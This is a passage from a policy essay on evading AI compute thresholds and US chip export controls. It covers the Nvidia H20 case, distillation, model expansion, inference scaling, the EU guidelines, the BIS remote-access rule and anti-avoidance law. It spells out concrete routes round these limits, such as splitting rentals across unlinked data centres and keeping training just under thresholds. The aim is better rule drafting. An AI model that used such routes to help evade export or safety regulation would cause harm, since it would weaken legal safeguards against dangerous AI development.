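The 2023 rule probably hindered Chinese users much more than the 2022 rule did, at least in training. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese users had no significant problems training AI on the H800, which agrees with BIS's finding that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training. It is hard to say how far behind the 2023 rule left them, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited H100s. Its success with H800s shows that a capable team could build very strong models with the chips it had, but more chips might still have helped.

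H20 sales also show how poorly TPP reflected what buyers wanted. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's Ascend 910C at 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, more than five times the H20's 148 trillion, yet Chinese companies were ordering hundreds of thousands of H20s. The H20 has faster memory, and many Chinese firms had built their systems around Nvidia's software. Some buyers also ordered H20s because they couldn't get enough other chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that Huawei had enough stockpiled parts for only about a million 910Cs.

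### Compliance or circumvention

Nvidia has consistently presented these chips as ordinary compliance. A spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The company later described its 800 series as "fully compliant with export control regulations". Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, defended the H20 and related chips on similar grounds. He called the idea that Nvidia was trying to trick the government "laughable" because the company had so much to lose.

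Critics focused on the purpose of the controls. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* quotes Wayne Lam of the research firm CCS Insight, who thought the A800 looked like a repackaged A100 designed to avoid the restrictions. The Institute for Progress blames loopholes and slow updates for giving Chinese companies access to powerful US hardware. Fortune (2023) described the redesign as a "clever tweak" to protect hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

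Nothing in the measured values suggests that Nvidia broke the law. Whether it gamed the limits depends on how far the danger fell along with the measured figure. With the A800 and H800, it fairly clearly did. Nvidia cut their interconnect speed by a third and a half respectively but left processing alone, and the chips lost little of the training capability that worried BIS. The H20 is a mixed case. Its TPP and peak training speed are both 85% below the H100's, so the rule limited training as BIS wanted. But for inference with few users the H20 is no worse than the H100, and anyone who thinks inference was the main danger by 2025 has good reason to call it gaming.

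### The licence requirement of April 2025

In spring 2025 the Institute for Progress urged BIS to stop the pending H20 orders under a different part of the regulations, which forbids exports of certain chips to China for use in a "supercomputer". This restriction can apply even to chips within the TPP and density limits. The institute calculated that a Chinese company could put no more than about 2,700 H20s in one data centre without creating a supercomputer as legally defined. To avoid the restriction, the 1.3 million chips on order would have had to be spread across around 500 centres, which the institute thought implausible given how much developers gain from concentrating chips.

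Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports for this reason. The licence requirement took effect in mid-April and in practice stopped sales. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia wrote down $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, and AMD wrote off $800 million over the MI308, a chip it had adapted to the same limits. The H20 was still under the limits of 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for density, which the government had not lowered. The government restricted the chip because it had decided that, in these quantities and for these buyers, the H20 was too likely to end up in a supercomputer.

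A manufacturer can't easily design around a restriction of this kind, because slightly lowering a chip's score doesn't exempt it. But companies can no longer tell from the published limits what they may sell, and Nvidia had invested billions in a product that met those limits. The government can also easily reverse such a decision, and in July 2025 it said it would grant licences for the H20 after all.

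## How training can stay under a compute limit while capability rises

Nvidia kept its chips under the US limits while preserving qualities that the rules did not measure. A developer facing a limit on training compute has more ways to do this, because different mixes of computation can produce similar capability and a law may not count every kind. Pistillo and Villalobos analyse four: training a finished model further, reusing an existing model, enlarging a small one, and using more computation each time a model answers. They caution that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings in training compute. They also wrote at the end of 2024, when reinforcement learning and long reasoning during use were only beginning to take large amounts of computation.

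### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Legislators have to decide whether the operations used in fine-tuning count towards a model's total. The EU counts them, while Executive Order 14110 was unclear. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would apparently have counted them only if the starting model was already above 10^26 operations, so a developer could have started just below that figure and fine-tuned past it.

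Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it usually took little compute and was so common that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. To set the cutoff, they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that could be expected to add general capability. In the data they used, a model's prediction error varies by about 1% by chance, so they required an improvement of 2%. Under the scaling law they applied, error falls with compute raised to the power 0.15, so a 2% improvement takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%.

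At the time, that cutoff was above nearly all known practice. The largest ordinary case Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 was about 14%. The cutoff leaves a small gap, since a developer could train with 9 × 10^24 operations, add 14% and reach 1.03 × 10^25 without the addition counting. A bigger problem is that the calculation counts fine-tuning and pre-training operations equally. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

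Reinforcement learning, in which software rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, has since made that assumption much harder to defend. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, most developers of language models once used about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on everything after it. Around September 2024, researchers found new ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in steps before answering. These methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to refine. Epoch AI stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and varies with the test used.

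In the cheaper version, the later training costs 10% as much as pre-training, so the 15% rule would not count it, even though it replaced $180 million of pre-training. California's SB 53 avoids this mistake by including all later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. New York adopted nearly the same wording in March 2026. But counting all later training only raises the cheaper model's total from $20 million to $22 million, compared with $202 million for the older kind. Most of the difference is computation that the developer no longer needs, so no method of counting can include it.

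Counting reinforcement learning compute toward the limit will matter more if it becomes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase this compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to equal it in eight months, though Epoch AI doubts that such growth could last much beyond a year.

### Reuse of an existing model

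Pistillo and Villalobos group three techniques under model reuse. In distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher", which is usually larger. Kickstarting also uses a teacher but lets the student surpass it. Reincarnation starts reinforcement learning from an earlier model's results instead of from scratch. In each case, the developer benefits from computation already used to train another model.

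They estimate that reuse can cut the compute needed by up to about ten times, but the evidence for that figure is mixed. One kickstarted model matched a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Reincarnation cut compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the aim was to equal the earlier model, but only 2 to 5 when the aim was to beat it. Both results come from reinforcement learning experiments, not from training large language models. For distilled language models, the paper's clearest comparison shows the same performance with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Several of its other examples are about model size, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and a smaller student is not necessarily as capable.

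Distillation has become more useful since then. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that small models learn to reason better, and with less compute, by copying a large model's written reasoning than through reinforcement learning of their own. A developer can therefore pass on the gains of compute-intensive training to a model that never went through it.

Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and a developer wants the capability of a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training a typical language model takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token of training data, so training this one from scratch takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the limit. The developer could instead train a student with 40 billion parameters on the same amount of data, with 1 trillion of the tokens written by a teacher with 400 billion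 parameters. Training the student takes 60% less compute, and the example assumes that it performs as well as the larger model, as the distilled models in the comparison did. The teacher needs only about 2 operations per parameter for each token it writes, because it isn't being trained.

| Computation | Operations | Counts towards the student's total in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^24 | Yes |
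| Writing 1 trillion tokens with the teacher | 0.8 × 10^24 | Yes, unless the data are public |
| Student's legal total | 5.6 × 10^24 | Under the limit |
| Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |

The last column follows the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which exclude the compute used to train a teacher model. They do count the compute used to generate synthetic data, including data the developer discards, so the result depends on how much text the teacher generates. If the teacher generated 7 trillion tokens and the developer kept the best trillion, the student's total would rise to 1.04 × 10^25 and exceed the threshold.

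Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could either cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold or set a threshold ten times lower for models built by reuse, which in the EU would be 10^24 FLOP. Either rule would cover the student in the example. The first would also cover a hobbyist's tiny model trained on a few thousand answers from a large one, however weak the tiny model was. It would also be hard to apply, because models routinely build on each other's outputs, according to CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank. The second would spare the hobbyist, but it assumes that reuse cuts training compute tenfold, which may overstate the saving for language models.

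New York briefly adopted a version of the first correction. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the original RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model, and described distillation as training a smaller model "with similar capabilities". Those words would have excluded the hobbyist's model, but someone would have had to test whether the capabilities were similar. The state removed the clause in March 2026, nine months before the law was due to take effect, in a revision that aligned most of the law with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

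If the developer in the example used another company's model as the teacher, it may never have trained anything above the limit. It could also have trained the teacher itself and kept it off the market. Pistillo and Villalobos call such a teacher an "incognito" model, and note that the tactic's success depends on whether regulators check for models that a company uses only internally.

### Model expansion

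In model expansion, a developer takes a small trained model, adds new parameters and trains the enlarged version. The enlarged model learns faster than one of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. Published compute savings range from about 20% to 76%. The highest figure comes from an image model, while the language models in the same experiment saved 39% and 60%. Many of these tests used BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards, so the savings at 10^25 operations could be quite different.

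If the law counts each training stage separately, a developer can stay under a compute limit by training a small model and then enlarging it. Each stage could use 6 × 10^24 operations and remain below 10^25, although the total would be 1.2 × 10^25. A cumulative count prevents this. The EU's wording already suggested a cumulative count in 2024, and the Commission has since confirmed that the compute used to train reused parameters counts. In California and New York, the words "other material modifications" would probably have the same effect.

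The other way works even when all the compute is counted. If expansion saves half the compute, a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 operations takes 6 × 10^24, including those used to train the small model. Pistillo and Villalobos would therefore lower the EU threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. Lowering it for only one technique is hard to justify, because a developer could halve its compute with a better training algorithm and keep the full threshold, although the resulting model would be just as capable. A regulator that wanted to correct for every saving would need a list of techniques, a discount for each, and new experiments whenever developers improved one of them.

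### Extra compute at the time of use

A model trained with 10^24 operations, in the usual proportion of model size to training data, needs about 10^11 operations to write each token. A user or developer can use far more inference compute by letting the model reason at length, or by having it write a thousand answers and selecting the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace about 100 times as much training compute. Beyond that, performance usually stops improving, except in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute.

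Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, reduces similar findings to a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Using that much compute for training would exceed the EU threshold a hundredfold, but the model's legal total stays at 10^24. Ord also reports that OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times the compute of the company's smallest reasoning model, so the point at which extra inference stops helping had already moved a long way by early 2025.

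None of the three laws that Pistillo and Villalobos examined counted inference compute. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the main threshold regimes still did not address it. Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting extra inference into its training equivalent and adding it to the total. If a developer ran the 10^24 model with 1,000 times the usual inference compute, the extra inference would equal a hundredfold increase in training compute, and the law would treat the model as a 10^26 model.

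Inference compute is hard to include in a threshold because, unlike training compute, it depends on who is using the model and for what. The same model could be below the limit when drafting an email and above it when working on a hard problem. As Ord puts it, current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and a threshold that included inference would have to regulate dangerous uses. He suggests a lower training threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. The rule would still apply to models rather than uses, but a regulator would have to decide which models qualify, and by now most of the leading ones could.

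Pistillo and Villalobos thought that cost might limit the problem. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 1,000 times the compute costs $10. That is far too much per answer for a popular chatbot, but very little for someone who needs only one answer, such as a way to break into a particular computer system. Cost therefore limits widespread use of such capability more than it limits use by a few determined people.

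Developers can also train a model to produce directly the answers it previously needed a lot of inference compute to reach. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. The model played against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations to find moves much better than its first guesses. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of that search directly, and repeated the process with the improved model. A language-model developer can do something similar by using a lot of inference compute to produce good answers and then training on them. The EU counts the compute used to generate such data if the data are private. The list in SB 53, as Orrick gives it, does not mention data generation.

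Governments could instead apply controls when people use a model, for instance through the cloud companies that run it. Ansari rates twenty such measures and finds that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. None of them is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed on five.

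### Whether developers have done this deliberately

Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT each took about 100 times as much training compute as the last, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. This might look like threshold gaming. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's spending on experiments probably rose.

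Epoch AI gives an ordinary commercial explanation. Reinforcement learning offered a better return than more pre-training, but OpenAI lacked the time, data and spare compute to apply it to a model as large as GPT-4.5. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he thought OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI was unsure how much that mattered.

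The legal position at the time supports this explanation. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, that comes to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.6 × 10^26 operations. OpenAI would have had to train GPT-5 with over 90% less compute than GPT-4.5 to get under the EU's threshold. The United States had no 10^26 threshold to avoid either, because President Trump had revoked the executive order in January and California's governor did not sign SB 53 until September.

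DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, fell below the EU's compute threshold. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained the underlying model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 operations. R1's success led EU policymakers to consider changing the threshold, according to Pinsent Masons. But DeepSeek had a more pressing reason to limit its compute, because US export controls restricted its supply of chips. A developer that only wanted to avoid the EU's duties could have used nearly three times as much compute.

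There is no public record of a developer choosing a model's size because of a legal compute threshold. The nearest thing to evidence is a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, which warns that cumulative counting could lead companies to skip minor safety modifications to stay below 10^25. The warning describes an incentive without admitting to any conduct, and it comes from a party that wanted looser rules. The paper also asks the Commission to raise the threshold to 10^26 and to stop counting synthetic data. For a company just over the line, winning either change could be cheaper than redesigning a model.

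Developers do not seem to be avoiding the EU line in large numbers. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably cross it within months. The notch model predicts this when the burden of crossing is small compared with the value of a larger model. It is little evidence of how developers would respond to a ban.

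A few cases of gaming could easily have gone unnoticed. Few developers publish their training compute. The Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25. Even with an exact figure, outsiders would not know why the company stopped there. Internal planning documents might explain the decision, but developers rarely release them.

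## Drafting rules that are hard to evade

A developer can usually stay below a compute limit legally by distilling a larger model or running a small one for longer, because legislators set the limit as a number but left much of how to count compute unspecified. Legislators can respond by naming each technique in the rule and stating how to count it. They can also add a broad standard that covers any conduct that defeats the rule's purpose.

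In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when officials decide what the law requires. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule because the legislator sets it before anyone drives, whereas a ban on "excessive speed" is a standard because a court decides afterwards which speeds were excessive. Rules take more work to write, since someone has to study the problem in advance. Standards take more work to obey and enforce, since every driver and every court has to interpret them. Rules therefore save work overall when the same situation recurs often, and standards do when cases are rare and varied.

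Large training runs are rare and varied, which favours a standard, but a developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a run before it learns whether it has broken the law, which favours a rule. Suppose a firm earns €10 million more by building to just under a line. It keeps the money under a precise rule, but under a standard it might face a 30% chance that a court finds the product abusive and imposes a €40 million penalty. The expected cost is €12 million, so the firm drops the plan. A firm with a harmless product also drops its plan if its lawyers can't assure it that its risk is lower.

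Legislators often combine the two, keeping a number for ordinary cases and adding a standard for attempts to get round it.

### Precedents from tax, banking and drug law

The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule, in force since 2013, lets the tax authority cancel the advantage a taxpayer gains from an "abusive" arrangement. The tax advantage must have been a main purpose, and the arrangement must be one that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". Under this "double reasonableness" test, a taxpayer wins even if the judge finds the arrangement unreasonable, as long as other people could reasonably think it acceptable. The judge must consider the policy behind the tax provisions, any contrived steps, and any intention to exploit shortcomings in the law. In its first opinion, in 2017, the independent panel that advises on such cases found that it was unreasonable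 to reward employees with gold bullion to avoid tax on their pay.

A similar test for AI would probably catch a developer that secretly trained an enormous model only to distil it into a product just under the limit. It would not catch a developer that used distillation because it was cheaper, since many reasonable engineers would do the same.

Under the US economic substance doctrine, courts check whether a transaction changed anything besides the tax bill. In Gregory v. Helvering (1935), a woman wanted to take shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She created a second company, had the shares transferred to it, and dissolved it within days, keeping the shares. Each step matched the wording of the tax code, but the Supreme Court disregarded the second company because it had no business purpose. Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 2010. A transaction must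 now change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax.

A developer that split one training run between two subsidiaries, so that each reported half the compute, would clearly fail this test. Nvidia's H20 is a harder case, because the company had little reason other than the export limits to make it slower than the H100. A regulator that applied both conditions strictly would condemn nearly every product made to comply with a limit, including those that complying made less dangerous.

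US banking law has a narrower rule, which makes it a crime to split a cash transaction to avoid a report. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so someone with $24,000 who deposits $8,000 on each of three days to avoid the report commits the offence, even if the money was obtained legally. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), a gambler had gone from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each to pay a debt. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew splitting was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, and prosecutors now need to prove only that a person knew of the reporting duty and meant to avoid it.

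Chemists can get around a list of banned drugs by slightly altering a listed molecule. The Analogue Act of 1986 therefore treats a substance intended for human consumption as a banned drug if its chemical structure is substantially similar to a listed drug's and it has, or the seller claims or intends it to have, a substantially similar effect. McFadden v. United States (2015) concerned a man who sold "bath salts", stimulants labelled as unfit for human consumption. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know the law controlled such things.

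A legislator could copy this for AI by extending a limit to any model "substantially similar" in capability to those above it. That one clause would cover both distillation and efficient training. It would also cause disputes over which models are similar, because two models can score alike on one test and very differently on another.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chip export controls restrict shipments, but a customer can use a chip without possessing it. In the mid-2020s, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips appeared free to rent time on them in neighbouring countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS published an interim final rule against this practice, meaning one that takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The rule aims to prevent circumvention "through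 remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS, 2026). The agency's documents use "super intelligence" for advanced AI in general, so the term doesn't refer to the systems that legislators have proposed to ban.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to certain foreign data centres. It applies when the exporter has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies from restricted countries. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' processing scores. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

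An Nvidia H200 has a TPP of 15,832. A data centre can therefore offer these customers 757 H200s (11,984,824 TPP), but 758 (12,000,656 TPP) would exceed the limit. Three of Nvidia's newer 72-chip GB300 racks stay 2.8% below the limit, and a fourth exceeds it. National Law Review compares this limit with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. That rule would have let each customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence.

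The limit restricts how fast a customer can compute, but not its total computation. Running at 40% of their top speed, 757 H200s complete about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. They could match the pre-training of the model behind DeepSeek's R1 in about four months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take them more than ten years. The limit is therefore a serious obstacle to training the largest models but only a small one to training models like DeepSeek's of early 2025.

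Much of the rest of the text addresses predictable ways to get around the threshold. BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be digital, so two buildings can count as linked without a dedicated cable between them.

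The rule depends on where a customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS had used this wording for chip sales since 2023. In May 2026 it confirmed that the wording still applied to subsidiaries operating elsewhere, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). Under the new rule, exporters must also find out whether the data centre checks its customers for direct or indirect ownership or control from a restricted country. BIS said it wanted to prevent avoidance through restructurings and spin-offs.

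A much broader provision deals with intermediaries. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is from an unrestricted country but trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides them to one. The last condition, read literally, could include a European developer that sells a Chinese manufacturer access to an ordinary model.

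To stop exporters from avoiding liability by not asking questions, US export law counts awareness of a high probability as "knowledge" (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). If a data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping.

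A data centre might buy chips to serve local customers, then switch to Chinese customers a year later. BIS treats that change of use as a new transfer, and whoever controls the chips needs a licence for it, even if they had no part in the original sale. An exporter that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement. Manufacturers also can't avoid the rule by building US chips into a foreign server, because BIS has suspended the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of US content.

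BIS kept the power to impose a licence requirement by notice, to deal with arrangements nobody foresaw. The agency can inform a party that specified items present an unacceptable risk of ending up in the restricted use (National Law Review, 2026). An exporter can therefore comply with the published threshold and still need a licence, as Nvidia did with the H20 in April 2025.

BIS's one exclusion covers computing power that a customer uses only for a "commercial recommender system", the software that ranks products in an online shop or posts on a social network. The exporter must report the arrangement, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. But the same chips can also train a language model, so the exclusion works only if the operator can see what its customer is running. Katten also found that the rule's preamble seems to contradict its text, since it gives operators serving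 recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence.

The rule leaves other gaps. National Law Review notes that it doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips installed there. BIS also left the technical definition of a covered chip unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A chip built to stay outside that definition, as the H20 was, apparently wouldn't count towards the 12,000,000, though the older supercomputer restriction could still apply to it.

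### A customer that divides its demand

Suppose a Chinese developer wants 1,400 H200s and rents 700 at each of two data centres in Japan. Each site provides it with 11.1 million TPP, below the limit, but together they provide 22.2 million. If one operator runs both sites as a single pool, they are linked, and anyone who knowingly supplies chips for this purpose needs a licence.

If unrelated operators run the sites, the answer depends on what the developer does with them. It could train one model across both, sending updates over the internet. The sites would then work as a unit, and BIS could argue that the customer had linked them, but the operators might not know. The developer could also generate training data at one site, copy it to the other, and train there. Those sites would be hard to call a unified whole, although all the work goes into one model.

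An older control makes the division harder. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. BIS now reads this to cover data centres where such an entity is the sole or main remote user, with more than 50% of the total compute. If each Japanese site has 1,000 H200s, the developer uses 70% of each site's compute, so the older control applies even though neither site exceeds the new limit. To avoid both controls, the developer needs two unlinked sites with at least 1,400 H200s each.

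A rich customer could do this and keep adding sites. The check BIS spells out covers who owns the customer, not what else the customer rents. A clause like the one on cash deposits would fill the gap by making it an offence to split a rental to avoid the limit. But the offender would usually be a foreign company beyond the reach of US courts, so BIS had good reason to place the duties on those who supply and hold the chips.

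It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. If ten unrelated Chinese firms each rented 100 H200s at one site, they would together use 15.8 million TPP, though none would come close to the limit alone. Morrison Foerster and Holland & Knight describe the limit as applying to access by restricted "companies", which suggests a combined total, but Katten advises operators to track compute for each customer group.

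### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's compute threshold address similar questions. They generally count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, but not purely diagnostic tests. The Commission expects a developer to estimate the total before a large training run begins. The developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of when it can foresee crossing the threshold.

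The guidelines also define when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider with duties of its own. The change to the model must be significant, and the Commission's indicative test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations, the company would have to use more than 10^25. If the original developer hasn't published its figure and the company can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. When the original model is above the threshold, this substitute is lower than a third of its actual compute, so the company has a reason to ask for the real figure.

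One-third is lenient compared with the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed, and companies could avoid reaching it by splitting the training between them. One company could train a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another could add 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.19 × 10^25. Because the second company added only 32%, the one-third test on its own would not make it a provider. The Commission would have to rely on the cumulative total, on its discretion about what counts as a significant change, or on its power to designate a model as posing systemic risk.

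| Route round the limit | US remote-access rule | EU threshold and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the work | Adds capacity across linked data centres | Adds compute across training stages, including the training of reused parameters |
| Working through someone else | Covers customers that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them | Makes a modifier a provider above one-third; excludes the training of a teacher model |
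| Changing things later | Treats a change of use as a new transfer | Counts later training towards the total |
| Withholding information | Presumes the exporter's knowledge | Substitutes a third of the legal threshold for an unknown figure |
| A method nobody foresaw | BIS can require a licence by notice | Commission can designate a model below 10^25 |
| Arguing that the case is harmless | Exclusion for recommender systems, or a licence application | Provider can contest the classification |

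BIS was writing against an adversary and made nearly every clause as broad as it could, while the Commission was writing mainly for companies that want to comply and gave them formulas and worked examples. The two texts differ most in how they treat work done through someone else. A US exporter may need a licence because of a model that its customer's customer supplies to a Chinese firm, whereas a European developer can distil a teacher model of any size without adding the teacher's training compute to its own total. Companies can plan around the European text more confidently, whether their purposes are honest or dishonest. The Commission's guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

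### Objections and replies

Breadth is most troubling in criminal law, because people should be able to know in advance what could send them to prison. Wilful violations of US export law carry up to 20 years in prison, and a phrase like "linked data centers" leaves room for honest error. The Supreme Court said in McFadden that requiring knowledge reduces this problem, because it protects people who didn't know the relevant facts. This works for the remote-access rule only if prosecutors have to prove actual knowledge, and BIS's presumption about silent data centres would be a weak basis for a conviction. It would be safer to reserve prison for clear and deliberate violations and attach milder consequences to the broad standard. Britain's anti-abuse rule does roughly this, since its main effect is to cancel the tax advantage. The same caution would apply to the Sanders and Casar bill if it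 combined prison terms with a vague clause on circumvention.

Broad rules also burden firms that have done nothing wrong. Holland & Knight expects significant new compliance work for chip designers, exporters, cloud companies and data centres. Katten advises lenders to examine the customers of the data centres they finance. The law on splitting cash deposits shows that such rules can seriously harm innocent people. In 2013 the US tax authority seized almost $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a small Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly deposited her takings in amounts below $10,000. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and the government eventually returned the money. In 2019 Congress restricted such seizures to money from illegal sources or money that someone had split to hide another crime.

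A high threshold partly protects against this. A data centre with fewer than 758 H200s and no links to others can't exceed the remote-access limit, whoever its customers are. Its suppliers still have to collect evidence about those customers, so a standard form that BIS accepted as sufficient would help small operators a lot.

A third objection is that BIS is too small to apply such a detailed rule. In the mid-2020s it had only about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, and case-by-case licensing creates more work for its staff in Washington. The rule compensates by making sellers do the first checks, and the presumption of knowledge gives them an incentive to do so. This should work reasonably well against careless data centres, but less well against a customer with forged ownership papers, because the seller sees only what the data centre has collected.

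The most serious doubt is whether BIS had the power to make all of the rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and transfers of items. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that "providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), because the provider ships nothing to the user. Cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS explicit authority over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale note that BIS itself had argued for the bill, apparently because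 it thought it needed the extra power.

BIS can reply that its new section regulates chips, not services. An exporter needs the licence to send a chip to a particular kind of data centre, and export law has long restricted shipments by end use. That argument is good for new shipments but weaker for chips already in place, although BIS can point out that its regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user. It is weakest for data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the limit and only want to continue. They have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, but WilmerHale could not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

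BIS's position is weakest on past deployments. It maintains that the 2023 words "for an entity" always included a data centre's main remote user, and it advises companies that did not read them that way to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its statements about earlier deployments "contestable". A company that had followed the agency's published advice would have a strong claim that it lacked fair warning. It might have to wait for an enforcement case to make that claim, because the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging a federal agency in court. The Remote Access Security Act would settle most of the argument about future rentals, but it would not make earlier rentals illegal.

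## Capability creep: how a fixed limit comes to permit more

OpenAI used about the same amount of compute to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. If a law had capped training compute at GPT-3's level in 2020, the same cap would have permitted gpt-oss-20b in 2025.

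This is capability creep. It requires no bad faith, because better training methods save developers money whether or not a law limits compute.

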